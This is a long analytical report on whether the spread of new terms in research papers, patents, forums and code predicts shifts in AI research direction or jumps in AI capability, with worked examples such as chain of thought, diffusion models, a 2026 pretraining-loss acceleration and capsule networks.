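Suppose last year's papers were 90 percent topic A and 10 percent topic B, and a new paper is half and half. Its novelty is 0.74. If next year's papers are 60 percent A and 40 percent B, the field has moved toward the paper, so its transience is 0.03 and its resonance (novelty minus transience) is 0.71. If the field stays at 90 and 10, the resonance is zero, even though the paper was unusual. Borges and Cajueiro built the measure on 168,757 publications from 25 journals and conferences. The measure doesn't depend on any one term, but calculating it takes a year of later papers, so it identifies a change in the field only after the change has begun.

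### What drove changes in language research

If new methods change a field's direction, their names might be worth watching. Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, tried to find out what had driven changes in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. They used programs to extract the names of tasks, methods, datasets and evaluation metrics from 55,366 papers published between 1979 and 2022. For 16 tasks, such as machine translation, they calculated how the task's share of papers changed over a period, and how the methods, datasets and other tasks mentioned alongside it changed.

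They then applied a causal discovery algorithm called DirectLiNGAM. Suppose X affects Y, and the random influences on both are not normally distributed. A regression of Y on X leaves variation in Y that is independent of X, but a regression of X on Y leaves variation in X that still depends on Y. The algorithm uses this asymmetry to decide which variable is the cause.

Pramanick and colleagues found that the main driver of research in 2018–2022 was a method for eight of the 16 tasks, another task for six and a dataset for two. Transformers were the main driver for language modeling and machine translation, and pre-trained language models were for question answering and summarisation. In 2003–2017, the main driver of language modeling had been recurrent neural networks. The researchers conclude that tasks and methods drive research most, followed by datasets, and that metrics matter little.

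The rankings are much less secure than they look. For machine translation in 2018–2022, the estimated effects were:

| Driver | Type | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Method | 0.2515 |
| METEOR | Metric | 0.2507 |
| Language generation | Task | 0.2503 |
| WMT | Dataset | 0.2470 |

The largest effect is less than 2 percent bigger than the smallest, and a metric has the second-largest effect, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that metrics matter little. The differences are just as small for earlier periods.

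The analysis also has no lead time, because Pramanick and colleagues measured the change in a task and the change in its possible drivers over the same interval. Transformers could have become common in translation papers before, during or after the growth in those papers. Even if they identified the causes correctly, the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change by tracking use of the word "transformer".

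Finally, DirectLiNGAM assumes that nothing outside the data affects both sides of a causal link. Pramanick and colleagues tested this by adding random noise, and the links in their causal graph kept probabilities above 0.5, a low threshold. They left out funding and authors' institutions.

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. The researchers brought up funding and software, and they described a cycle that repeats every few years. After a key paper, many people apply its method to every task they can think of, because the work is easy and likely to succeed. Once the obvious applications run out, more researchers study the method's flaws or look for alternatives, and eventually one of them finds the next method.

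Interviewees also named benchmarks and the funding tied to them as a cause. One recalled that DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for risky ideas until about 2001 and then began to demand yearly scores. Some thought this had deprived neural networks of support until 2011, because the networks did not do well on evaluations straight away. Others thought shared benchmarks had helped the field progress.

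The third cause was shared software. As one interviewee put it, "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Free toolkits and ready-trained models cut the time a new student needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. Research then concentrated on a handful of models. In 2021, 46.7 percent of papers in the ACL Anthology cited BERT, while no other paper has passed 27 percent in any year.

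If this account is right, a word like "BERT" spreads because of an earlier event, the release of a model that anyone could download and adapt. The word would still help forecast the next year or two, because the wave of easy applications is fairly predictable once it has started, but a forecaster might get more warning from the release itself. The interviews have their own weaknesses. The interviewees were explaining events in hindsight, in the months when ChatGPT first became popular. Nearly all of them worked at Western institutions, and all had stayed in the field long enough to publish at least three papers. They agree with Pramanick and colleagues that methods matter, but they name causes that the algorithm could not have found.

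### Scoring a forecast from 2018

Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to forecast the direction of AI research in *Predicting Research Trends From Arxiv*. They collected about 4,800 language papers and 12,400 machine learning papers that appeared on arXiv between June 2017 and December 2018. They scored each paper by

z = (its citations − average for papers of the same age) / standard deviation of those citations

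where "the same age" means posted within ten days of it. This puts new papers on the same footing as old ones. BERT had only 20 citations by the end of 2018, but it had been out for about two months and its z-score was 12.0. A paper on an earlier kind of word representation had 261 citations and scored 11.2.

One of the researchers then read the abstracts of the top 100 papers in each field and labelled their tasks and methods. In language research, most of the leading tasks involved generating text. In machine learning, the most prominent methods were reinforcement learning and adversarial techniques, which are used to fool neural networks or make them harder to fool. Eger and colleagues predicted that these would remain the leading approaches in the short and medium term, and speculated that work on text representations, such as word embeddings, would gradually decline.

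| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation leads language research | Papers on language models rose from under 340 a year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025 at five AI conferences | Right |
| Text representations decline | BERT reached 46.7 percent of language papers in 2021 | Wrong for the first few years |
| Reinforcement learning stays prominent in machine learning | 5.6 percent of conference papers in 2017, 6.1 percent in 2025 | Right, with little growth |
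| Generating data gains on classifying it | Papers on diffusion models rose about 16-fold between 2022 and 2025 | Right, through a different method |
| Adversarial techniques stay prominent | Attacks on language models kept the subject alive, but under new names such as "jailbreak" | Unclear |

The forecast about text generation was the best. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers had begun to recast old tasks as text generation. For example, programs that find the names of people and places in a sentence traditionally labeled each word, but newer systems wrote out a list of the names. The tasks kept their names, so counting task names would have missed much of the shift.

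Eger and colleagues ranked BERT as the second most promising language paper, but they filed it under "text representations", a category they wrongly expected to fade. Their forecast for image generation also named the wrong method. The leading papers in 2018 used generative adversarial networks, but the later growth came from diffusion models.

It was once unclear whether language researchers would catch up with the rest of machine learning in using reinforcement learning, when only 5 percent of leading language papers mentioned it. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard stage in training language models, so a forecaster who read the 5 percent as a sign that the method suited language poorly would have been badly wrong.

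The forecast can't be scored strictly because it had no deadlines or thresholds. It also mostly predicted that what led in 2018 would keep leading. Such predictions are usually correct because, as Ofer and colleagues found, large topics tend to stay large. They provide little evidence about whether a new term can signal a change in direction.

### Lead-lag analysis

To find out which of two sources changes first, researchers shift one in time until it best matches the other. Suppose a topic makes up 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 8, 6 and 5 percent of research grants over eight years, and 2, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 8 percent of papers. The table shows how the two series correlate when each year's grants are paired with papers from the same year or a later one.

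| Papers come after grants by | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.43 |
| 1 year | 0.83 |
| 2 years | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0.88 |

The fit is best at an offset of two years, so grants lead papers by two years in this example. Offsets of one and three years fit nearly as well, and real data are noisier, so an estimated lead of two years could easily be one or three.

In *Who Leads Whom* (2010), Shi, Nallapati and colleagues compared the timing of topics in computer science papers and grants. They fitted one model with 150 topics to about 471,000 paper abstracts and 17,000 abstracts of US National Science Foundation (NSF) grants, mostly from 1991 to 2008, so that each topic meant the same thing in both collections. They calculated each topic's yearly share of each collection, then subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation to remove differences in size. Finally, they looked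 for the time offset at which the paper and grant trends matched best.

Papers led grants on 49 topics, grants led papers on 67, and the two moved together on 34. Papers were two years ahead in security and cryptography, while grants were three years ahead in neural networks. There was no lag in mobile networks or data structures. For kernel machines, a family of machine learning methods, the share of papers rose while the share of grants fell. So a forecaster cannot assume that one source always leads, and has to work out the order from the topic's own history, which is not available for a new topic.

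A lead does not show that one source influenced the other. If a breakthrough prompts researchers to write papers that appear a year later and to apply for grants that they receive two years later, papers will lead grants by a year even though neither caused the other. One check is to compare changes from year to year, because any two rising series correlate well at almost any offset. Another is a Granger test, which measures whether the past values of one series improve a forecast of the other beyond what the other's own past values provide. Adding a third series, such as the number of papers on the presumed breakthrough, helps show whether both are following it. Shi and colleagues didn't run tests like these, though their estimates for a given topic agreed when they changed the number of topics in the model.

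The delay between grants and papers gives a rough check on whether the grants could have funded the papers. According to *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (2026), only about 35 percent of NSF grants yield at least half of their eventual papers within a year, and about half do so within two years. A three-year lead, as in neural networks, is therefore long enough for the grants to have funded many of the papers. When grants and papers rise in the same year, as in mobile networks, something else is more likely to have caused both increases.

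Lead-lag results in other fields are just as mixed. *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora* (2026) compares topics in economics with citations to related Nobel-winning work between 1970 and 2018. Topics in finance and macroeconomics rose at almost the same time as the citations, while a topic on economic growth rose earlier.

*LeadLag LDA* tracks new or newly emphasised keywords to estimate which outlet publishes an idea first. A simple version of the method put computer science conferences and journals in the order that people in the field already accept.

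Lags can also mislead when the sources differ in size. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) measures, for each keyword, how many years the number of Chinese papers trailed the American number. For "neural network" in 1987, the gap was six years. But if two countries take up a term in the same year and both double their output of papers on it annually, the one that produces a quarter as many will reach any given count two years later. Comparing the term's share of each country's papers avoids most of this problem.

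### Preprints, patents and company reports

Preprints give a forecaster earlier data than journals and conferences. In *A Lead-Lag Analysis of the Topic Evolution Patterns for Preprints and Publications*, Hu, Dong and colleagues put the delay from peer review at three months to a year and a half. BERT, for example, was on arXiv by October 2018 and in Eger and colleagues' ranking by December, but did not appear in conference proceedings until June 2019. Pramanick and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the ACL Anthology delays their results for this reason and leaves out papers published only on arXiv.

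Hu and colleagues compared 117,913 astrophysics preprints with 166,191 journal papers from 1992 to 2011 and found that topics lost popularity much earlier in journals. Part of that difference may come from the growth of arXiv, which opened to astrophysics only in 1992. As more researchers joined, its topics would have kept growing for longer even if interest in them had not.

Patents mostly come after papers. Salatino and colleagues found that only 7.2 percent of computer science topics appeared first in company patents, and 3.0 percent in company papers. The average wait they found was 6.7 years, but it can be longer. According to *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), papers on human-computer interaction published before 2000 were first cited in a patent an average of 10.4 years after publication. The mix of subjects in patents did not follow the mix in papers, so a surge in papers on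 one subject was a poor guide to what companies would patent.

The order may be different in biology. Ofer and colleagues found that the yearly number of papers on CRISPR, a gene-editing method, correlated at 0.93 with the number of patents filed in the same year and at 0.98 with the number filed the year before. They read this as a sign that patents lead papers. But the numbers of papers and patents both grew steeply, so a high correlation was likely at either offset. A forecaster couldn't have used a one-year lead anyway, because patent applications typically take 18 to 36 months to enter public databases, according to *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (2026).

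After appearing in patents, a technical phrase may reach job advertisements and companies' calls with investors. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The diffusion of new technologies*, identified phrases linked to new technologies in all three sources and used them to track hiring. Hiring for a new technology starts in a few places and takes around 50 years to spread fully across the United States. The first jobs go to highly skilled workers, and the average skill level falls as the technology matures. About 56 percent of the most economically important technologies came from Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, so a forecaster could look for an AI term in job advertisements from those places first. The study covers only technologies that turned out to matter, so it can't show how many phrases in patents never reach a job advertisement.

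Company text also tracks adoption rather than research direction. An investor call that mentions generative AI may report a product, an investment or only an ambition. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) uses a language model to sort passages from the calls of about 15,000 firms between January 2019 and September 2025 by whether they give evidence of adoption, investment or results. This works much better than counting mentions of a term, and its 2024 estimates of generative AI adoption by industry roughly matched those from job advertisements. However, it still measures what companies did with existing research.

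Poleg, in *AI Broke Out Three Different Ways*, plotted the share of US companies' annual reports that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence" next to the number of AI research articles and the number of machine learning questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Mentions in annual reports surged last. Poleg did not calculate a lag, and the three series count such different things that a precise lag would mean little.

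New terms usually appear first in papers, then in patents, then at companies, but this pattern may be weakening in AI. "Harness engineering" started with a developer's remark, and use of "recursive self-improvement" rose sharply after a company announcement. When companies do the leading research, their announcements can come before the academic papers, so someone who follows only arXiv will see a new direction late.

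### Forums and code

Social media reacts to new work faster than journals do. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Shuai, Pepe and Bollen of 4,606 arXiv preprints, in which mentions on Twitter (now X) came sooner than downloads and over a shorter period.

*Early Indicators of Scientific Impact* (Akella, Alhoori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether early online attention predicts citations. It took 12,374 articles from 2015 across many disciplines, recorded the online response to each one in June 2016, and used it to predict citations in 2017 and 2020. The features included mentions on Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and blogs. The best predictor was the number of people who had saved the article in Mendeley, a program for organising references. This makes sense because a researcher who saves an article may well be planning to cite it, while posting about it takes almost no effort. Mentions and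 followers on Twitter also helped, but less.

The study is about individual articles, and a term can spread through many articles that each get little notice. Still, it suggests that a forecaster should give more weight to signs that people are using an idea in their work than to signs that they are talking about it. The studies of slang on Reddit suggest the same, since words lasted when well-connected groups kept using them.

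Code is better evidence of what people use than posts are. Gururaja and colleagues counted mentions of software libraries in ACL Anthology papers and found that one library after another rose and fell, with each new leader more dominant than the last. Papers name the libraries their authors used, so these counts track practice more closely than fashionable phrases do, though they are still delayed by conference publication.

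GitHub repositories, package downloads and the tags on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, could give earlier dates. Any of them could replace grants in Shi and colleagues' calculation, but they need careful cleaning first, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and uploaders choose their own models' tags. Monthly counts would also be better than yearly ones, which cannot show a lead of three months.

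Poleg warns that developers may leave Stack Overflow for other platforms, so a fall in machine learning questions there does not necessarily mean that fewer people are doing machine learning. Programmers who now ask a chatbot instead leave no public trace on the forum.

Papers with Code, once the main index linking machine learning methods to papers, code and benchmark results, closed in 2025. Any count of papers by method that relied on its labels has no source after that. A forecaster who wants to continue the series from another index should first compare the two indexes' counts for the same earlier years. Otherwise, a change in labels could look like a change in research direction.

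## Dates of new terms compared with dates of capability gains

The capability claim is that the use of a new term rises before a marked gain in what AI systems can do. No published study seems to have tested this statistically. A few researchers have compared research activity with benchmark scores, and the dates of well-known terms and systems are on record, so a rough comparison is possible.

### Research activity and benchmark scores

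Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared how fast several measures of AI grew over the decades. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, and computing power about every two. They also built a benchmark index from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, such as English-to-German translation on a particular set of sentences. The index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, which amounts to a 10- to 16-fold rise per decade.

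They fitted all of these measures with a formula that economists use for the output of an industry:

output = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

K is computing power, L is the number of people working in computer science, and A is a constant fitted separately for each measure. The exponents come from the accounts of US research firms, which spend about 80 percent of the value they add on pay. If computing power doubles every two years and the workforce stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, every two years, and so doubles in ten. Douglas and Verstyuk found the same rate for papers and patents. The formula explains 88 percent of the variation in papers and 73 percent of the variation in the benchmark index, though the index has only 14 yearly values.

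The analysis does not test which measure moved first, and smooth growth would make such a test very hard. If a quantity doubles every ten years, shifting its curve two years later is the same as multiplying it by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. The constant A would absorb that difference, so the fit would be about equally good whether papers led benchmarks by two years or trailed them by two years. A lead is visible only where a curve bends or jumps. Douglas and Verstyuk also counted all AI papers, not just those that used new terms.

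*Tracking AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez, 2020) proposed a database of AI systems, tests and results for the European Commission. The database was meant to show what abilities a system has, since a good result on one task may not carry over to a slightly different one. The two-page proposal reports no comparison of research activity with progress. In a longer report, *AI Watch* (2020), the same researchers planned to count publications and results in each area of AI alongside the scores.

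*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. According to AI Watch (2021), the Commission service that ran the project, communities that included both universities and companies seemed the most likely to beat existing records. This finding could help a forecaster decide whose vocabulary to follow, but it doesn't show that new terms come before new records.

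Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, classified benchmarks each year as new, improving, stalled or abandoned. They found that heavy research on image classification coincided with continuous progress, but that patterns across computer vision as a whole "elude simple narratives about benchmark intensity and progress".

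### When capabilities accelerated

New benchmark records are now too frequent to be useful for dating capability gains in this comparison. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. Between 31 March 2025 and 5 March 2026, nine models in a row set a new record on it, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6. The longest gap between records was about two months, so any term whose use began to rise in that period was followed by a record within that time, even if the two were unrelated.

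A change in the rate of progress is a better event to look for because it is rare. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) searched for one in four measures:

- the index;
- METR's time horizon;
- a combined score on maths tests;
- a score on WeirdML, a coding test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines a system's time horizon as the time humans need to do tasks that the system can complete unaided half of the time.

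Combining maths tests of different difficulty requires a common scale. Epoch AI used a standard model from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and a model whose ability is one unit higher is right 73 percent of the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea to put models on one scale even when they had not taken the same tests, and found that the method could detect rapid accelerations.

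Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It scored each curve by how well it predicted the next six months, repeating the test with one more data point each time. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, so that month is the best single date for the acceleration.

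WeirdML showed no speed-up. AI companies may not have trained their models for that kind of test, or a year of earlier data may have been too little to reveal a change. The other three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, where computers can check answers, so other abilities may not have accelerated in the same way.

The date of the acceleration is also open to dispute. In a 2026 addition to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the writer nostalgebraist pointed out that only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024. The scores of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, about two, but not until late 2025. A term that took off in early 2025 would have come after OpenAI's acceleration and before Anthropic's.

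### Five terms and their dates

The yearly counts below come from Khanbayov and Kurban's study of five AI conferences. These conferences close submissions roughly five to seven months before they meet, so the papers counted for 2025 were submitted between about October 2024 and May 2025. Monthly arXiv counts, like the ones Chen and colleagues made for "recursive self-improvement", would date a rise in a term's use more precisely, but researchers rarely publish them for individual terms.

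| Term | Early use | First public systems | Rise in conference papers | Related gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Speech recognition, decades ago | GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 | Under 340 in 2022, 944 in 2023 | LAMBADA score from 68 to 86 percent, May 2020 |
| Diffusion model | 2015 | Image generators, mid-2022 | 128 in 2022, 757 in 2023 | FID on ImageNet from 6.95 to 4.59, May 2021 |
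| Chain of thought, test-time compute | January 2022, August 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | "Reasoning": 47 in 2024, 216 in 2025 | Capability score of 127 for GPT-4o, 149 for o3 |
| AI agent | Old word, applied to language models by 2023 | Auto-GPT, March 2023 | 12 in 2024, 51 in 2025 | 67 points on SWE-bench in one year |
| State space model | Control engineering, then deep learning in October 2021 | Mamba, December 2023 | 11 in 2024, 42 in 2025 | First result above chance on Path-X, 2021 |

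**Language models.** The term became common well after the capability gain. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It scored 86 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the previous best was 68 percent. For the next two years, the five conferences accepted fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword. In 2023 they accepted 944, which were submitted between about September 2022 and May 2023, 28 to 36 months after GPT-3. The term's share of all papers rose from at most 3.9 percent in 2022 to 7.8 percent in 2023 and 18.8 percent in 2025.

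ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, in the middle of that submission period. Some of the 944 papers were already with reviewers by then, so its release can't explain the whole rise. But the timing suggests that researchers responded when models became easy to use and famous, more than two years after the scores jumped.

**Diffusion models.** Whether diffusion papers came before or after the capability gain depends on which gain is counted. The method dates from 2015, and in 2020 Ho and colleagues made it produce good images. In May 2021 OpenAI researchers reported that diffusion models had beaten generative adversarial networks, the leading method until then, on images from the ImageNet collection. They measured this by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The 128 diffusion papers of 2022 were submitted between about October 2021 and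 May 2022, 5 to 12 months after that result but 2 to 10 months before image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public in the summer of 2022.

So the rise in papers came after the benchmark gain and before the product. A forecaster interested in the product could have made some use of it, though the full count for 2022 wasn't available until NeurIPS announced its accepted papers that September. Diffusion models reached 11.8 percent of conference papers in 2024 and fell to 10.6 percent in 2025, although the number of diffusion papers kept rising.

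**Chain of thought and test-time compute.** "Chain of thought" is the best candidate for a term that appeared before a capability gain. Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. They showed a language model a few worked examples that included the intermediate steps, and the model then wrote out its own steps. This raised the score of Google's largest model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 18 to 57 percent. Thirty-two months after the paper, OpenAI released o1-preview, which had learned to produce long chains of thought through reinforcement learning.

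The idea did have that lead, but counting uses of the term would not have given a forecaster the same lead. The paper that introduced the name also reported the first gain on GSM8K, so the term gave no warning of that gain. Researchers were already having models write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" in November 2021. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the "chain-of-thought" keyword grew between 3.3- and 4.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, and almost all of the 2025 papers were submitted after o1-preview came out. A forecaster in 2022 would also have had to pick this term out from many other new names for prompting methods.

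The related phrase "test-time compute" means the computing power a model uses while it answers, rather than during training. It was in the title of a much-discussed paper in August 2024, about five weeks before o1-preview was released, which was too late to give much warning.

The keyword "reasoning" is harder to interpret. Nearly all of its 216 papers in 2025 came after o1-preview, which fits the view that a new capability creates vocabulary. But its 47 papers in 2024, up from none in 2023, were submitted between about September 2023 and May 2024, before the release. A tally during 2024 would have shown a rise a few months before the acceleration. However, part of the rise was probably relabelling, and the 2024 count was complete only in late September, about two weeks after o1-preview.

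**Language-model agents** are systems that take actions, such as running code, to finish a task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index for a gain of 67.3 percentage points between 2023 and 2024 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The largest rise in papers on language-model agents, from 12 to 51, came after that gain, in the following conference year.

If the capability gain is dated later, the new terms came first. The software developer Willison (2026) described the models of November 2025 as an inflection point at which many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. All of the 2025 conference papers were submitted at least five months before that. Khanbayov and Kurban's four overlapping agent keywords add up to more than 150 papers in 2025, so the rise was larger than any single keyword suggests.

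State space models process long sequences with less computation than transformers. In 2021 one of them became the first model to do better than chance on Path-X, a test that requires tracing a path through an image fed in as a long string of pixels. Mamba, the best-known model of this type, appeared in December 2023, and the number of related papers rose almost fourfold from 2024 to 2025. The main benefit is the reduced computation, which the capability indices don't measure, and Epoch AI did not list the design among the changes behind the 2024 acceleration. The term's date can't yet be compared with a dated gain on a general index.

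### Why the words came late

The simplest explanation is that capability gains lead to new terms. Once a system does something impressive, researchers test it, copy it and look for its flaws, and they need a name for it in their papers. This fits the timing of "language model" and most of the rise in "reasoning". It also fits the cycle that NLP researchers described to Gururaja and colleagues, in which a wave of papers follows each successful method.

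The models evaluated in academic papers also seem to be falling further behind the best ones available. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the models in 12,242 papers with the best at the time. The gap widened by about 4.07 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the median paper was about 10 points behind. The record rose by about 15 points in 2025, so 10 points is roughly eight months of progress at that pace. The study suggests slow publication and the cost of using the best models as possible causes, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

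A second explanation is that more computing power drives both. Cheaper and more plentiful chips let companies train better models and let more researchers run experiments, so papers and scores rise together without either causing the other. Douglas and Verstyuk model this with a formula in which computing power and people produce every kind of output. They also note that the chip maker Nvidia's revenue grew from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022, which suggests that AI was getting a growing share of computing. But computing power grows fairly smoothly, so it explains long trends better than it explains why one keyword nearly tripled in a single year.

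Company secrecy could also hide cases in which a term came before a capability gain. Suppose a company devises a method in January and gives it an internal name, releases a product based on it the next January, and the first outside paper on the subject appears that March. The public record would show the term appearing two months after the product, although the company had coined it a year before the release.

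AI companies do withhold technical details about their models. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it described the training only in general terms. Two months later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published a method that rewards a model for answers that a computer verifies as correct, and called it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". That name is now standard, but companies may well have been using this kind of training under other names before o1-preview came out.

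Leaks can partly make up for this. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve grade-school maths problems. In July 2024 it reported that the project was now called "Strawberry" and aimed to improve reasoning. Press reports later connected Strawberry with o1. The name Q* became public about ten months before the product, a longer warning than "test-time compute" gave. But counting papers would not have picked it up, and rumours about unreleased projects are often wrong.

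If secrecy is common, it biases paper counts toward methods that companies didn't think worth hiding or that academics could afford to study. State space models have years of open papers and no visible effect on the general indices, while the training behind o1 had a large effect and almost no papers under its later name. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that paper counts will improve as a warning while the leading work is done inside companies.

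### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token. Companies usually keep such data private, so its release makes it possible to look for a public term that signaled a hidden change in advance. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a text the model had not seen, so a lower value means better prediction.

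Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that "labs rarely share this kind of data".

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. These rates correspond to yearly drops in perplexity of about 2 percent and 14 percent. The public learned of the change about nine months after it began.

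The exact size of the change is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set was small, and the way its models divide text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact. METR now estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

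Raschka recalls that most of the attention in 2025 and 2026 went to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and to agent harnesses, while pretraining kept improving but was "boring". Use of the term "recursive self-improvement" rose sharply in September 2026, seven months after the break. A forecaster who relied on popular terms in 2025 might well have concluded that pretraining was finished.

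*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that the fall matches what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. On this account, the company fixed its problems and applied a backlog of ideas all at once. The explanation is plausible, but Brockman's remark came at about the same time as the break, so it did not forecast the change.

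In hindsight, one term, "scaling laws", looks like a successful forecasting signal. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power. The term went from 19 conference papers in 2024 to 63 in 2025, and researchers submitted those papers at least nine months before the break. But in that period researchers were also applying scaling laws to reinforcement learning and test-time compute, so the growth was not a specific signal about pretraining.

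It is also unclear whether the fall in loss was a capability shift. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own index of capabilities has a matching break. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, which can raise test scores even when loss barely changes. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. The loss broke from its trend about 17 months after o1-preview, so a term could have appeared before that break but after o1-preview.

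### Why five cases cannot give a rate

The five terms above are in the table because they are already known to have become important, and the table has no forgotten terms for comparison. Even if all five had clearly come before the capability gains, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate at which terms come first would run from about 48 to 100 percent. That calculation assumes a random sample of independent events, but these cases are neither random nor independent, since chain of thought and the current kind of AI agent both depend on language models.

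A single acceleration in capabilities is also a weak test, because any term flagged earlier appears to predict it. Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria flagged 71 topics on 2022 data, all before reasoning models arrived in 2024. These topics included federated learning and contrastive learning, which had little to do with reasoning models. A fair test would have to match each term in advance with the particular ability it was supposed to improve.

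Some of the data for such a test already exist. Douglas and Verstyuk have record histories for thousands of tasks and datasets, so a researcher could date the jumps on each one and use tasks without a jump as the comparison. Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria flagged 63 percent of the topics that exploded and 27 percent of those that didn't. If terms rose before jumps and comparison cases at those same rates, the study would need about 28 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The general indices have so far shown only one or two accelerations, depending on whether Anthropic's is counted separately from OpenAI's.

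## False signals from hype, relabelling and faulty counts

The five terms in that comparison all named methods that turned out to matter. Many other terms grow just as fast at first but never become important, and sometimes the apparent growth is only a counting error. A forecaster can guard against most of these false signals, but the precautions take time or labour, or reduce coverage.

### Fashionable methods

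In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published the first working capsule network, a design for recognising images. Convolutional networks, the standard method at the time, detect the parts of an object but discard much of the information about their positions, so they may classify an image as a face even when the eyes and mouth are in the wrong places. A capsule is a group of neurons whose output represents whether a part is present and how it is positioned. Capsules for the eyes and the mouth each predict where the whole face should be, and the network recognises a face only if the predictions agree.

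The first capsule network matched the best systems on MNIST, a simple handwritten-digit recognition test, with far fewer parameters than a comparable convolutional network. Noor (2025), in *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash?*, recalls that the press called the idea "potentially revolutionary" and an "amazing breakthrough".

*Capsule Network Several Years Later* (Ridho, Dwi and colleagues, 2024) counts papers with "capsule network" in their titles in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Its figures imply 17 papers in 2018, 50 in 2019 and 7 in 2023. Google searches for the term peaked earlier, at the start of 2018, and their yearly total had halved by 2023.

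Capsule networks would probably have misled a forecaster. The Scopus paper count grew 2.9-fold in a year, the term was new, and papers on it appeared at ACL, CVPR and NeurIPS. The four warning signs from the AI conference test, applied to the Scopus counts, would have flagged the topic in 2019. It would then have needed 150 papers in a single year to count as an explosion, but it never passed 50.

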